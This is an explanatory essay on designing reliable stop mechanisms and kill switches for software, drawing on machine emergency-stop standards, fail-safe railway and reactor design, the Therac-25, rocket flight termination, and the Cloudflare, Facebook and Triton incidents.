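# Reliable stop mechanisms for deployed software, and their use for AI systems

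## What is a stop mechanism, and what must it do?

A stop mechanism is everything needed to bring a running system to a safe halt: the sensors or people that notice trouble, the person or program that decides to stop, the path that carries the order, the part that carries it out, and a check that the system has halted. Factories, railways, nuclear plants, stock exchanges and companies that run large computer programs have them. AI agents, which are AI models with tools and credentials that let them act as well as answer, need them too. The halt should leave the system in its safe state, the condition in which the stopped system does the least harm. "Off" is the safe state for a circular saw but not for the engine of an aircraft in flight.

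The red button on a factory machine is a good place to begin, because engineers have written down exactly what it must do.

### The emergency stop on a factory machine

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets the rules for the emergency stop button in standard 13850. ISO put the current edition, *Safety of machinery* (2015), under periodic review in October 2025. A single human action must be enough to start the emergency stop. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode of the machine, but it must not interfere with other protections such as fire suppression or the release of a trapped person. Once someone has pressed the button, the stop stays engaged, and start commands have no effect on the halted operations until a person deliberately resets the stop.

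The reset must not start the machine. It only makes a restart possible, and a separate start command must follow. This separation matters because the person who releases the button may not be able to see a colleague whose arm is still inside. IEC (2016), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard 60204-1 on the electrical equipment of machines, requires every emergency stop command to be reset before the machine can run. For wireless control panels, IEC's *Amendment 1* (2021) requires an extra reset at a fixed location if a reset on the portable panel is inadequate according to the risk assessment.

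ISO also requires a design in which the decision to press the button "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". The designer must therefore decide in advance how fast the machine should slow down, in what order its parts should shut off, and which parts must keep their power. A magnetic chuck, for instance, which grips a workpiece by magnetism, may have to stay on while everything else stops. Because these decisions have already been made, the operator can press the button on suspicion alone. A payment system does not meet this requirement if an engineer must work out what else will break before shutting it down.

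The button itself must be a physical object, but the standards leave room for software elsewhere in the stop mechanism. In *Standards and options for e-stops*, a round-up in the trade magazine *Control Design*, several manufacturers' engineers answered a reader who had asked whether an emergency stop could be software. Pam Horbacovsky Klancewicz of Omron replied that the standards do not permit touchscreen buttons, and that the switch needs a "direct opening" action. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), the previous edition, explains that this means the push itself separates the electrical contacts through rigid parts, without relying on a spring. Dan Zachacki of Mitsubishi Electric described an electronic function called "safe torque off", which cuts the current that lets a motor exert force but leaves the motor's controller switched on. IEC also accepts electronic removal of power.

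ISO classes the emergency stop as a "complementary protective measure" and forbids manufacturers from using it as a substitute for guards and other safety functions. The first edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), called it a "backup measure". The emergency stop cannot replace other protections because it does nothing until a person has noticed the danger and reached the button, and by then a hand may already be in the press. Klancewicz writes in Control Design that the function does not prevent people's exposure to the hazard.

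A stop mechanism handles whatever gets past the main protection, which has to work even when nobody is alert. The technical manual of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) describes how employers protect workers from industrial robots that operate apart from people. They put up fences and interlocked guards, and they install light curtains, pressure-sensitive mats or scanners that detect people. In most circumstances, the robot automatically goes to a safe state when a worker enters the guarded space. The closest software equivalent of the fence is a limit on what a program can do, such as a cap on how much money it can pay out or a short list of accounts it can access.

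### Three kinds of stop

The IEC sorts machine stops by what happens to the power feeding the actuators, which are the motors and cylinders that produce movement. The machine examples below come from Klancewicz's answer in Control Design; the software analogues are illustrations.

| Stop category | What happens | Machine example | Software analogue | Allowed in an emergency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
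| 0 | Power goes at once | Pulling the plug and waiting for the machine to run down | The operating system ends a program instantly, with no chance to save its work | Yes |
| 1 | Controlled stop under power, then power goes | A drive slows the motor along a set ramp, then cuts its output | The program refuses new work, finishes or cancels what it has in hand, then exits | Yes |
| 2 | Controlled stop, power stays on | A normal production stop, with the machine ready to start again | The program stays loaded and logged in, but a setting tells it to do nothing | Only under a narrow exception |

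The choice between categories 0 and 1 depends on a risk assessment of the particular machine. Cutting the power immediately does not always end the danger soonest. Zachary Stank of Phoenix Contact gave Control Design the example of a fast-moving flywheel, which may keep spinning and stay hazardous for a long time after its power is cut. Braking it under power and then disconnecting it is safer.

Software can continue to have effects after it is stopped. Ending a program instantly does not recall the payment orders it has already placed in a bank's queue, and it can leave a transfer half done, with the money gone from one account and not yet in the other. A program that gets a few seconds to cancel its outstanding orders may well do less damage. But an orderly shutdown relies on the faulty program to carry it out, so engineers commonly set a time limit, after which the operating system ends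 the program by force.

Klancewicz explained that Category 2 does not suit emergencies because the power stays on after the stop, so the machine can start again without any further step. IEC allows an exception where removing the power would create new risks, as it might with an arm holding up a heavy load. The machine may then stand still with its power on, provided that something monitors the standstill and safely removes the power if the machine fails to stay still.

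A kill switch is a common software control that disables a feature, service or account at once, without a new software release. Many kill switches only change a setting, and the program keeps running with its connections and passwords intact. Under IEC's classification, this would be a category 2 stop. It would qualify as an emergency stop only if a separate mechanism checked that the feature stayed off and could end the program if it did not. A kill switch that revokes the program's credentials is stronger. The program still runs, but it can no longer do anything that requires those credentials, much as a motor under safe torque off cannot produce torque even though its controller is still powered.

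### Five steps from trouble to standstill

An emergency stop includes the equipment that halts the machine as well as the button. ISO divides emergency stop equipment into input, processing and output elements. Its 1996 diagram shows the chain running from the button, through the control logic, to the contactors (heavy-duty electrical switches), valves, clutches and brakes that halt the motion. The European Commission likewise defines an emergency stop device to include both the control that a person presses and the components or systems needed to stop the hazardous functions.

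These descriptions start when someone presses the stop button. A full account also includes detecting the trouble and deciding to act on it, which come before the press, and confirming afterward that the system has halted, which a person or a machine can do. The five steps are therefore detect, decide, transmit, act, and confirm.

A server is a computer that runs programs for other people to use over a network. A busy service runs the same program on many servers at once, and each running instance is called a copy. The copies share the work, so the service keeps running if one of them fails. Engineers manage the servers through a control plane instead of one by one. The control plane is the part of the service that starts copies, configures them and shuts them down.

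Suppose an online shop runs 40 copies of its refund program. A faulty update makes each copy issue one duplicate refund every ten seconds.

A monitoring program detects the problem by comparing refunds with returned goods. It raises an alarm after four minutes, when the gap is too wide to be chance. The engineer on duty then decides whether to order a stop. Because returns surge after a holiday, the engineer spends three minutes checking individual payments before ordering one. The engineer transmits the order with a kill switch in the control plane, which changes a stored setting from "refunds on" to "refunds off". Each copy checks that setting every ten seconds. When a copy finds the setting off, it acts by taking no new refunds and finishing or cancelling the current one, which takes up to five seconds.

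All 40 copies should therefore have stopped fifteen seconds after the order. Confirmation shows that they have not, because the control plane lists only 39 acknowledgements and the shop's bank still reports a few payments. One copy has lost its connection to the control plane and is still using the old setting. The engineer finds it and cuts the power to its server eight minutes after giving the order.

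The stop time is the time from the order to stop until the last copy stops acting. If the order takes time *t* to reach a copy, and the copy then takes time *a* to stop acting, the stop time is the largest value of *t* + *a* among all the copies. Here it is eight minutes, although 39 of the 40 copies took at most 15 seconds. The average would be under half a minute, which would hide the delay in the slowest copy.

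Stop time also excludes the period before the order, when most of the damage in this example occurs. Forty copies make 240 wrong payments a minute, or 1,680 in the seven minutes it takes to detect the fault and decide to stop. After the order, the 39 obedient copies add fewer than 60 and the stray one adds 48. A better alarm would therefore have saved the shop much more than a faster kill switch. The balance shifts with other numbers. A fault that spreads or speeds up does more damage in each second after the order.

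The bank in the example can also use its payment figures to check whether the copies obeyed the order, since an acknowledgement shows only that a copy received it. Machine builders make a similar distinction. In the circuit that Klancewicz described for Control Design, two contactors cut the motor's supply, and a relay checks that the contactors moved when the operator pressed the button.

### Two ways of failing

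A stop mechanism can fail in two opposite ways. A failure on demand occurs when someone or something triggers the stop and it does not work. A false stop, which engineers also call a "spurious trip", halts the system when nothing required it. The stray copy in the refund program was a failure on demand, though it affected only a fortieth of the system. If the engineer had mistaken a real holiday surge for a fault, the result would have been a false stop, with thousands of customers waiting for their money.

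Measures against missed stops tend to make false stops more likely, and vice versa. A cover over a stop button prevents accidental presses but slows down anyone who needs to use it. An alarm that goes off at the smallest irregularity misses little but halts the business every week. For machinery, ISO has leaned towards accepting false stops. The 2006 edition of its emergency-stop standard advised that precautions against accidental presses should not make the button harder to reach. It also required that if the button's mechanism breaks, producing the stop command takes priority over holding the button in place. For machines that the operator stops by pulling a rope, the 1996 edition required a broken rope to trigger the stop automatically, with a possible exception for places such as open-cast mines. A design is called fail-safe when the loss of power, signal or a component leads to the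 safe state.

That preference makes sense when a false stop means losing an hour of production. It is much less clearly right for a hospital's record system, where stopping can itself hurt someone, so the designer has to weigh the two failures against each other case by case.

People notice a false stop when it happens, but a broken stop button looks the same as a working one until somebody needs it, which may not be for years on a well-run machine. ISO therefore told designers in 2006 to consider periodic testing for devices that people seldom use.

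### Two senses of "distributed"

Engineers use "distributed" to describe both the system that has to stop and the power to stop it, and the two meanings are easy to confuse.

A system is distributed when it runs in many places, as the refund program does. Linked machinery raises a similar problem on a smaller scale, which ISO handles through the "span of control", the section of machinery that a given button stops. By default, each button covers the whole machine. ISO permits narrower spans where, for example, stopping all the linked machinery could create additional hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. Spans may overlap, but people must be able to tell what each button covers. The operator of a large program must also choose between halting one copy, one feature, one region or the entire service, and needs to know which control does what.

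A stop channel is one complete path from the decision to stop to the part that carries it out. The power to stop is distributed when several people hold it, or when the command can travel by several stop channels. For example, a production line may have a stop button at every workstation. Where the risk assessment calls for it, IEC requires a stop command from any control station to work, so one operator can stop the machine alone. But if a machine needs more than one station to start it, IEC requires the operators to use all the start controls at the same time.

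Either kind of distribution can exist without the other. One person may hold the only switch for a program on ten thousand servers, while three people may be able to halt a program on a single server through two separate channels. The two kinds also affect reliability differently. Each additional copy of the program is another that could miss the order to stop. Giving another person a button makes it more likely that someone will press it in time, but also that someone will press it by mistake.

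## What happens when the stop mechanism loses power or contact?

The stray copy of the refund program kept running under its old setting while out of contact with the control plane. Railway and reactor engineers instead designed their systems so that losing power or contact triggers a stop.

### Stopping by taking energy away

A compressor on a train's locomotive pumps air into a pipe that runs the length of the train and fills a tank on every car. The brakes stay off as long as the pipe holds its pressure. When the pressure drops, a valve on each car lets stored air into the brake cylinder, which presses the brake shoes against the wheels. The driver brakes by letting air out of the pipe. If the pipe tears, the pressure also drops, and the brakes apply without the driver, using the air stored on each car. The pressure drop can take up to two minutes to travel along a long freight train.

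In a pressurised-water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. The rods absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. To shut the reactor down, circuit breakers cut the current to the magnets, and the rods fall into the core under their own weight. The Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, which are still part of US regulations, require a reactor's protection system to fail into a safe or otherwise acceptable state if it is disconnected or loses electricity or compressed air.

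Engineers call this arrangement "de-energise to stop" or "de-energise to trip". It is the usual meaning of "fail-safe", but that term overstates the protection. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis, points out that the term describes what happens when a system loses power, which is only one of the ways it can fail.

A part can also jam. *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), a notice from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reactor operators, describes such a failure at the Salem plant on 25 February 1983. The water level in a steam generator fell too low, and the protection system signalled both breakers to open. Opening either one would have shut down the reactor. In each breaker, a device that should have released when its voltage disappeared had stuck, so the current kept flowing. About 30 seconds later, the operators tripped the reactor by hand. Their control also sent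 current to a second device in each breaker, the shunt trip, which worked. The same fault had occurred three days earlier but went unnoticed because an operator had tripped the reactor at almost the same moment. The NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant* attributed the sticking to wear from improper maintenance.

To address this, reactor operators also wired the automatic signal to the shunt trip, so each breaker now opens if one device loses power or the other receives it. The NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1992) reviewed the records from 1986 to early 1991 and found only one breaker that had stayed closed because both devices failed.

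A stop mechanism can also fail to respond because its energy drains too slowly. In July 2013 a train with 72 tank cars of crude oil stood on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*, firefighters shut down the one running locomotive after a fire, which stopped the air compressor. The locomotives' separate brakes needed air pressure to hold, so they weakened as the air leaked out. The brakes on the cars should have come on when the brake pipe lost pressure, but it lost only about one pound per square inch a minute, too slowly to trigger the valves. The engineer had set seven hand brakes, but the train needed at least 17, and it rolled into the town and killed 47 people.

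### Stopping by supplying energy

Some stop mechanisms need energy to act, an arrangement called energise to stop. Designers choose it when a false stop would itself do serious harm. In IDC's engineering newsletter *Energize to Trip* (2009), the safety specialist Dave Macdonald gives the example of fire systems that drench a building or an offshore platform. If a broken wire could set off the deluge, the protection might be as dangerous as a fire. Emergency stops at aircraft refuelling points also use this arrangement, because there are many of them and their cables often break.

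Marszal's example is a hydrocracker, a refinery reactor that breaks heavy oil into diesel under high-pressure hydrogen. If the reaction runs away, a valve must open and release the hydrogen. But repeated sudden releases can peel the protective lining off the reactor wall, so the designers do not want the valve to open whenever the air supply fails. They make it stay shut without air and add a bottle of compressed air with enough to move it three times. If the main air supply fails, an alarm sounds and the operators can shut the reactor down slowly.

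The drawback of an energise system is that a fault in the stop channel, such as a loose wire, stays hidden because the plant keeps running. In a de-energise system, the same fault would halt the plant and somebody would repair it. IEC 61511, which covers safety systems in process plants, therefore requires energise systems to have alarms for both loss of the power supply and a break in the circuit.

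The equipment detects a break by continuously sending a small current around the circuit. Marszal describes a 24-volt circuit in which a resistor across the open switch lets through enough current to produce a reading of about 1.5 to 3 volts at the end of the line, which is too low to trigger the stop. If the reading disappears, the line has broken.

The 2003 edition of the standard also required a backup power supply. Since 2016 the standard has only advised one, a change that Marszal considers arguably "a little less safe". The dead-man system on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig's blowout preventer depended on batteries. In *Energise to trip?*, Foord and Howard conclude that systems that need power to trip can work, but that there are more ways to design them wrong.

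Most software kill switches are energise-to-stop. The stop order is a message, and it takes effect only if the network delivers it and the receiving program is still reading its messages. Very few have an equivalent of the trickle current, such as a harmless test message sent every few seconds, with an alarm for any copy that fails to respond.

### Dead-man controls and watchdogs

Software can also use the de-energise principle, with a repeated signal in place of the current. The oldest version relies on a person. The Railway Association of Canada's *Railway Freight and Passenger Train Brake Inspection and Safety Rules* (2017) define a "safety control" as a device that applies the brakes automatically if the locomotive's driver becomes incapacitated. The simplest form is a pedal that the driver must hold down. A slumped body or a heavy bag can also hold down a pedal, so other designs require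 the driver to press a button at intervals.

A watchdog timer does the same for a program. It is a countdown in a separate circuit that the program must keep resetting. If the program freezes, the countdown reaches zero and the circuit acts. A heartbeat is a similar signal sent over a network. The figures below are illustrations.

| | Driver's button | Watchdog timer | Heartbeat from a control plane |
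|---|---|---|---|
| Who sends the signal? | The driver | The program under watch | The control plane |
| How often? | Every minute | Every 100 milliseconds | Every 10 seconds |
| How many may go missing? | None, after a warning buzzer | None | Two in a row |
| What happens then? | The brakes come on | The circuit cuts the outputs or restarts the processor | The program halts itself |

Many watchdogs restart a faulty program, which helps keep a service running, but a watchdog used as a stop mechanism needs to leave the program stopped. Rockwell Automation's *De-Energize to Trip systems* describes a safety controller that sets all its outputs to zero when it detects a fault.

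It also matters which side sends the heartbeats. A program that must receive them from its supervisor stops itself when they stop arriving. If the program sends them instead, the supervisor can tell when they stop but still has to find a way to stop the program. Only the first arrangement would have stopped the stray refund copy. Operators use the same idea across large numbers of machines in the form of leases, which are permissions to act that expire at a set time unless someone renews them.

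### A faulty program can keep sending the signal

A simple watchdog detects a program that has frozen completely, but programs often fail only in part, and the watchdog can miss this. One routine may be stuck while another, whose only job is to reset the timer, keeps running for weeks.

A window watchdog treats a signal that comes too early as a fault, as well as one that comes too late. If the program should report every 100 milliseconds, the circuit might accept only signals that arrive between 80 and 120 milliseconds after the previous one. This catches a program stuck in a short loop that contains the instruction that sends the signal. A challenge-and-response watchdog sends a new number each time, and the program must return the right answer. The designer makes the answer depend on the functions that need checking, so a routine that merely repeats an old signal fails.

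A more demanding remedy ties the signal to useful progress. Each part of the program records when it finishes a piece of work, and the program sends its signal only if every part has finished something since the last signal.

Even this would not have stopped the duplicate refunds, because all 40 copies were running on time and finishing their work, although the work was wrong. To catch that kind of fault, the signal has to depend on a judgement made outside the program. The shop could have its monitoring program withhold the heartbeat when refunds no longer match returned goods.

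### How long should a program wait?

With any fail-safe link, a communication fault stops the program if it lasts longer than a set waiting time. The designer controls how often these halts happen by choosing that time.

Suppose the control plane sends each of the 40 refund copies a heartbeat every ten seconds, and the network loses one message in a thousand at random. A copy halts after missing *k* heartbeats in a row and needs up to five seconds to finish its current refund, so it stops at most 10*k* + 5 seconds after the last heartbeat it received. The control plane sends 345,600 heartbeats a day. The chance of losing any given *k* heartbeats in a row is 0.001<sup>*k*</sup>, so the shop should expect about 345,600 × 0.001<sup>*k*</sup> false stops a day.

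| Misses in a row before a copy halts | Longest time to stop | False stops among the 40 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 seconds | About 346 a day |
| 2 | 25 seconds | About one every three days |
| 3 | 35 seconds | About one every eight years |
| 7 | 75 seconds | Practically none |

Stopping after three misses looks like the obvious choice. It would have stopped the stray copy within 35 seconds of the engineer's order, after three or four wrong refunds. The copy actually ran for eight minutes after the order and issued 48.

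But real networks do not lose messages independently. If a network device restarts once a month and cuts contact for a minute, every copy misses six heartbeats in a row. With a limit of three, the whole shop stops paying refunds twelve times a year. Sending heartbeats twice as often and raising the limit to six would not help, because the program would still wait only 30 seconds. The wait has to be longer than the interruptions the shop wants to tolerate, which here means a limit of seven misses at the original heartbeat rate.

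The extra 40 seconds do the shop little harm. The kill switch still stops all reachable copies within 15 seconds, and the longer wait applies only to a copy out of contact, which could issue about four more wrong refunds. A machine that can injure someone in the first second cannot wait that long, so its owner has to accept more false stops or pay for a better link.

### Block, allow or keep the last settings?

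A control that a program relies on, such as a permission check or a settings file, can break even while the program stays in contact. A fail-closed control then blocks the activity, while a fail-open control lets it continue. *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), from the engineering blog Surfing Complexity, treats this choice as a trade-off between security and reliability. A third option is to keep using the last settings that worked.

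Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic on its way to other firms' websites, had two large failures in late 2025 whose effects depended on this choice. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explained that a database change had doubled the size of a file used to detect bots, or automated visitors. The file normally listed about 60 traits, and the software could accept no more than 200. Cloudflare's newer traffic software failed on the oversized file and returned error pages. The older software nominally failed open, letting requests through but giving every one a bot score of zero. The next program treated the zero as a real score, so websites with rules against bots turned away real people. Most traffic recovered about three hours later, after engineers restored an earlier version of the file.

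On 5 December, the use of a kill switch caused an outage at Cloudflare. Cloudflare (2025) reported that engineers used the switch to turn off some test rules, although they had never used it on a rule of that type. The switch skipped the rule correctly, but other code then looked for the rule's result, found nothing and failed. Customers with about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic got errors for about 25 minutes. TechInformed reported that Anthropic's status page listed Claude.ai as unavailable that morning.

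Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the repair plan that followed, told teams to assume that every connection between services would fail. By May 2026, Cloudflare had settled on a rule that its software uses the last good configuration where it can, which the company calls "fail stale". Where it cannot, the software fails open or closed depending on whether a reduced service is better than none. The bot detector now rejects a file it cannot read and keeps the old one, or lets the traffic through if there is no old one.

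That order makes sense for bot detection, where yesterday's file is nearly as good as today's and a few unwanted visitors do less harm than an outage. Failing closed suits controls where one wrongly permitted action does more harm than many refused ones, such as a check on who may log in or move money. Cloudflare's own login service failed closed during the November outage, and Prince reported that no user whose login failed had reached the application behind it.

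Keeping the last good configuration is a poor choice for the stop order. The stray refund copy kept its last good setting, which was "refunds on". An old setting is safe to keep only if it would do no harm for as long as contact might be lost, and permission to pay out money could do harm in that time. A designer can still apply Cloudflare's rule to the program's other settings, but the permission to act should have an expiry time and fail closed when it expires.

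## How is the stop kept independent of the system it stops?

An expiring permission will stop the refund program only if something other than the faulty code enforces the expiry. If the code that issues duplicate refunds also checks whether the permission has expired, one bug could break both functions. Engineers therefore try to make the stop mechanism independent of the system it stops, so that no single fault can both make a stop necessary and prevent it.

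### Five lines of independence

A stop channel can depend on the system it stops in any of five ways, through its sensors, its logic, its power, its communication path or the people in charge. The online shop could have all five problems.

| Line | How one fault could defeat the shop's stop | How the shop could separate the two |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The monitoring program counts refunds from the refund program's own log, and the faulty update leaves the duplicates out of the log | It counts payments from the bank's records |
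| Logic | The refund program has to read the "refunds off" setting and obey it | A separate program revokes the refund program's credentials |
| Power | The faulty update uses up processors and memory that the stop program also needs | The stop program has its own servers and electricity supply |
| Communication path | The fault floods the network that carries the stop order | The order can also travel over another company's line |
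| People | The team that wrote the update decides whether to halt it | An engineer outside the team can also order the stop |

Instrumentation Tools' *Trips and Interlocks* lists shared rooms, wiring routes and maintenance procedures among the connections that are easy to miss. Two channels with different designs can still burn in the same fire, or fail because the same technician set both incorrectly.

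### Separate safety systems in process plants

A refinery's ordinary control system adjusts valves and heaters to keep pressures, temperatures and flows near their targets. A separate safety instrumented system acts only when a reading passes a dangerous limit. For example, it shuts a reactor's inlet valves if the pressure climbs too high. Each safety function needs a sensor, a logic solver (the controller that decides whether to act) and a final element, usually a valve. IEC (2003), in guidance on its standard 61511, lists all three, along with the wiring, as parts that plants generally keep separate from the ordinary control system.

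IEC illustrates the reason with a level sensor that serves both systems. If the sensor fails and gives a low reading, the ordinary controller opens a valve to let in more liquid, and the level rises too far. The safety system should then act, but it receives the same low reading. A shared valve causes a similar problem, because if it sticks open under ordinary control, the safety system cannot close it either.

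The guidance allows a single shared sensor or valve if automatic checks catch enough of the dangerous failures and the safety system can still make the plant safe in time. But IEC warns that this is difficult in practice even at the lowest of its four safety integrity levels, which are grades of required reliability.

A second sensor of the same model protects against a random failure in the first, but gives less protection against a design flaw they share or sludge that plugs both. A different type of sensor helps with the design flaw, but sludge may still block both if they connect to the process in the same way. Using different types also makes mistakes more likely when technicians are unfamiliar with the parts.

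The two systems can still exchange information. A safety sensor may send its reading to the ordinary controller through an isolator, which keeps an electrical fault on one side from reaching the other. Comparing the two systems' readings helps reveal a faulty sensor. A plant may also have a manual shutdown switch that bypasses both controllers.

Plants differ in how far they go. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), a guide from an industry group, describes four arrangements.

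| Arrangement | What control and safety share |
|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Nothing; the two systems often come from different suppliers |
| Interfaced | A simple data link between the two controllers |
| Integrated | A network and sometimes an engineer's workstation, but not a controller |
| Common | A controller, sometimes with separate processors inside it |

Integrated control and safety systems were becoming more common in 2017, though few plants used a single controller for both. The 61508 Association warned that more integration increases the risk from hackers. Integration also makes it more likely that the same person or team will design, modify and maintain both systems, so one person's misunderstanding can end up in both.

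### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine in which software took over much of the work of separate safety devices. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs its history from lawsuits and government records.

Before the Therac-25, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) had built the Therac-6 and the Therac-20 with a French company. Both were older accelerators with a computer added for convenience, and could work without it. They kept their hardware interlocks, which are circuits and mechanical devices that block the beam when something is out of place. When AECL designed the Therac-25, it relied on the computer for many of these checks and decided not to duplicate all of the hardware.

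The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays, and a turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. For electron treatment, magnets on the turntable spread the beam to a safe concentration. X-ray treatment required a beam with about 100 times the current. This beam struck a target, and a filter then absorbed much of the output. If the turntable was in the wrong position for the strong beam, the patient could receive an enormous dose. The machine's software both moved the turntable and checked its position.

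Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 radiation therapy machines gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom died from the overdoses or their complications. One of the three was a man having his ninth treatment in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electron within eight seconds. The software set the turntable for electrons but left other parts of the machine set for X-rays. The beam came on, then the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the one prescribed. The operator pressed the key to continue, and the beam struck the man again as he was getting up to find help. Later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180.

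The operator had no independent way to notice the overdose. The radiation detectors gave a low reading because the beam was too intense for them to measure. The video display that should have shown the treatment room was unplugged, and the audio monitor was broken.

A different bug caused the sixth accident, in Yakima, Washington. The program used a counter to decide whether to check the turntable's position, and zero meant no check was needed. The counter could not go above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The program then skipped the check, and the operator happened to press a button at that moment.

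The best evidence for the interlocks' value comes from the Therac-20, whose software contained the same bug that caused the Tyler accidents. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, whenever new students began using the machine. He traced this to the unusual ways beginners edited the settings. Nobody received an overdose, because the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

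AECL had several warnings. After the second accident, in July 1985, the clinic's consultant recommended a separate device to verify the turntable's position, and the Canadian radiation regulator asked AECL to install one. AECL instead modified the existing switches and software, and claimed this made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude". In June 1986, after the accidents in Tyler, the company proposed a hardware circuit that shuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse, but had not installed it when the sixth accident happened. It agreed to add the separate turntable device only after that accident.

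Leveson and Turner blame the missing interlocks, but also poor programming practices, unrealistic risk estimates and a failure to follow up complaints. They could not establish which fault caused three of the six accidents. They advise designers never to make software solely responsible for safety, because there will always be another bug. Keeping some hardware backups does not fully solve the problem, because software often controls them, as Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, a look back 30 years later.

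### Ending a rocket's flight

Rocket engineers separate the stop from the vehicle along all five lines. A conventional flight termination system has its own radio receivers and batteries on board, so it can still work if the rocket's main computer or power supply fails. When the stop command arrives over a dedicated radio link, the system shuts down the engines or sets off charges that break the rocket open. *Flight Termination System Design*, part of an older set of US launch rules, requires the system to end the thrust of solid-fuel motors and disperse liquid propellant without detonating either.

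Traditionally, a range safety officer gives the order to end a flight. The officer works for the launch site, so the people who most want the flight to succeed do not make that decision.

The same separation applies to the sensors. A rocket steers with its guidance system, and a fault there could send it off course while its reported position still looks normal. The older rule *14 CFR § 417.307* (2012) therefore requires an independent tracking source to validate the guidance data before anyone uses it to decide whether to end the flight.

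The current US rule, in *14 CFR Part 450* (2021), requires a "highly reliable" flight safety system to have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence, meaning the operator must be 95% confident that the system would work at least 999 times in 1,000. Proving this by testing alone would take about 3,000 tests without a failure, so the rule also relies on design and analysis. The requirement applies separately to the equipment on the rocket and on the ground. If each part only just meets it and the two fail independently, about two stop commands in 1,000 will fail.

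Not every rocket needs a system of this grade. Draft guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2025) bases the requirement on the consequences of reasonably foreseeable failures.

The separate equipment must also not destroy a healthy rocket by mistake. An older rule, which CustomsMobile still listed in February 2026, covers the system that sends the termination command. It forbids any single point of failure that could block the command or send an unwanted one.

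### When the repair route fails too

A data centre has no equivalent of the rocket's separate receiver unless somebody installs one and keeps it separate. On 4 October 2021, Facebook lost its main network and its backup route at the same time. Facebook (2021) published this sequence the next day:

1. During routine maintenance, the company ran a command to check the spare capacity of its backbone, the private network that links its data centres. The command disconnected the entire backbone. An audit tool should have blocked it but had a bug.
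2. Facebook's smaller sites answer queries to the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. Their servers had instructions to withdraw their own routes from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres, since this normally meant that the local connection was faulty. Now every site lost contact and withdrew at once. The servers still worked, but nobody could reach them.
3. The engineers could not reach the data centres over the normal network, and the loss of DNS had broken many of the tools they used to investigate outages. The out-of-band network, a separate route for managing equipment, was down as well.
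4. Facebook sent engineers to the data centres. Security measures made it slow to get in, and even inside, the engineers found the equipment hard to modify.
5. The engineers restored the backbone and then brought services back gradually, because a sudden surge in traffic and electricity use could have caused more failures.

The outage lasted about six hours, according to Richard's *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (2022). In step 2, the response would have been sensible for a fault at one site, but all the sites lost contact at once, so it cut them all off.

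Facebook was trying to restart its services, but the same obstacles would have prevented its engineers from remotely stopping a program inside one of those data centres. The lost connections would have kept the program from reaching outsiders, but it could have gone on changing or deleting data in its own building.

Facebook did not explain why the out-of-band network failed. In the mailing-list discussion *FB Outage AAR I* (2021), George Metz guessed that the engineers had relied on DNS to find its addresses. If so, the out-of-band network had its own connections but depended on the same DNS as the main network.

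### Emergency access

Out-of-band management lets engineers command a machine over a connection that its ordinary traffic does not use. Many servers contain a small management computer that has its own network socket and can cut the power even when the main processor has frozen. For routers, a company can install a device that gives engineers access by telephone line or mobile network. But a separate connection is of little use if engineers have to log in through the system that has failed.

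Joyner, McCune and colleagues write in *Design for Recovery*, a chapter of a book from Google, that emergency credentials also cannot depend on single sign-on, the service employees normally use to log in to everything. They add that responders need a way to talk when the company's chat service is down, and that telephone conferences may not help, because many now run over the internet. Google puts self-contained critical services in racks in different parts of the world. In a global outage, engineers can start with the racks they can still reach and work outward from there.

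Short-lived credentials are normally safer because a thief has less time to use them, but they may expire during a long outage and lock out the people trying to end it. Joyner and colleagues conclude that emergency credentials must outlast any outage the company expects, despite the added security risk. In a stop mechanism, the engineer's permission to stop the program should therefore last longer than the program's permission to act, which should expire quickly.

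A company can also make a stop depend on another system when it tightens control over its own staff. Google sends many administrative commands, including commands to end a program, through a proxy that checks and records each one. The proxy can prevent serious mistakes, but if it breaks, it may block a necessary stop. Google runs several copies of the proxy and allows break-glass access, an audited way to bypass the normal rules in emergencies.

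### The attack on a safety controller

Any route that lets an engineer reach a stop mechanism may also let an intruder reach it. In 2017, attackers installed malicious software called Triton on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute. The attackers reached the safety system by moving through the plant's office and industrial networks.

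The Triton malware gave attackers complete remote control of a plant's safety system, so they could have prevented it from shutting the plant down in an emergency. The malware also contained bugs. Several controllers detected something abnormal, and the plant automatically went into a safe state. The investigation that followed uncovered the attack.

The plant had dedicated safety controllers, and their fail-safe design worked only because the attackers had made mistakes. Such controllers guard against accidental faults in ordinary control, but they offer much less protection against an attacker when a network connects the two systems. Two separate controllers rarely fail together by accident, but an attacker can disable the safety system first and then cause the emergency.

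The FBI advises plants to put safety systems on isolated networks and never to connect the workstations that program them to any other network. Where other systems need data from the safety system, a one-way gateway can send the data out without letting anything in. The FBI also recommends locked cabinets and an alarm whenever someone turns a controller's key switch to the position that allows reprogramming.

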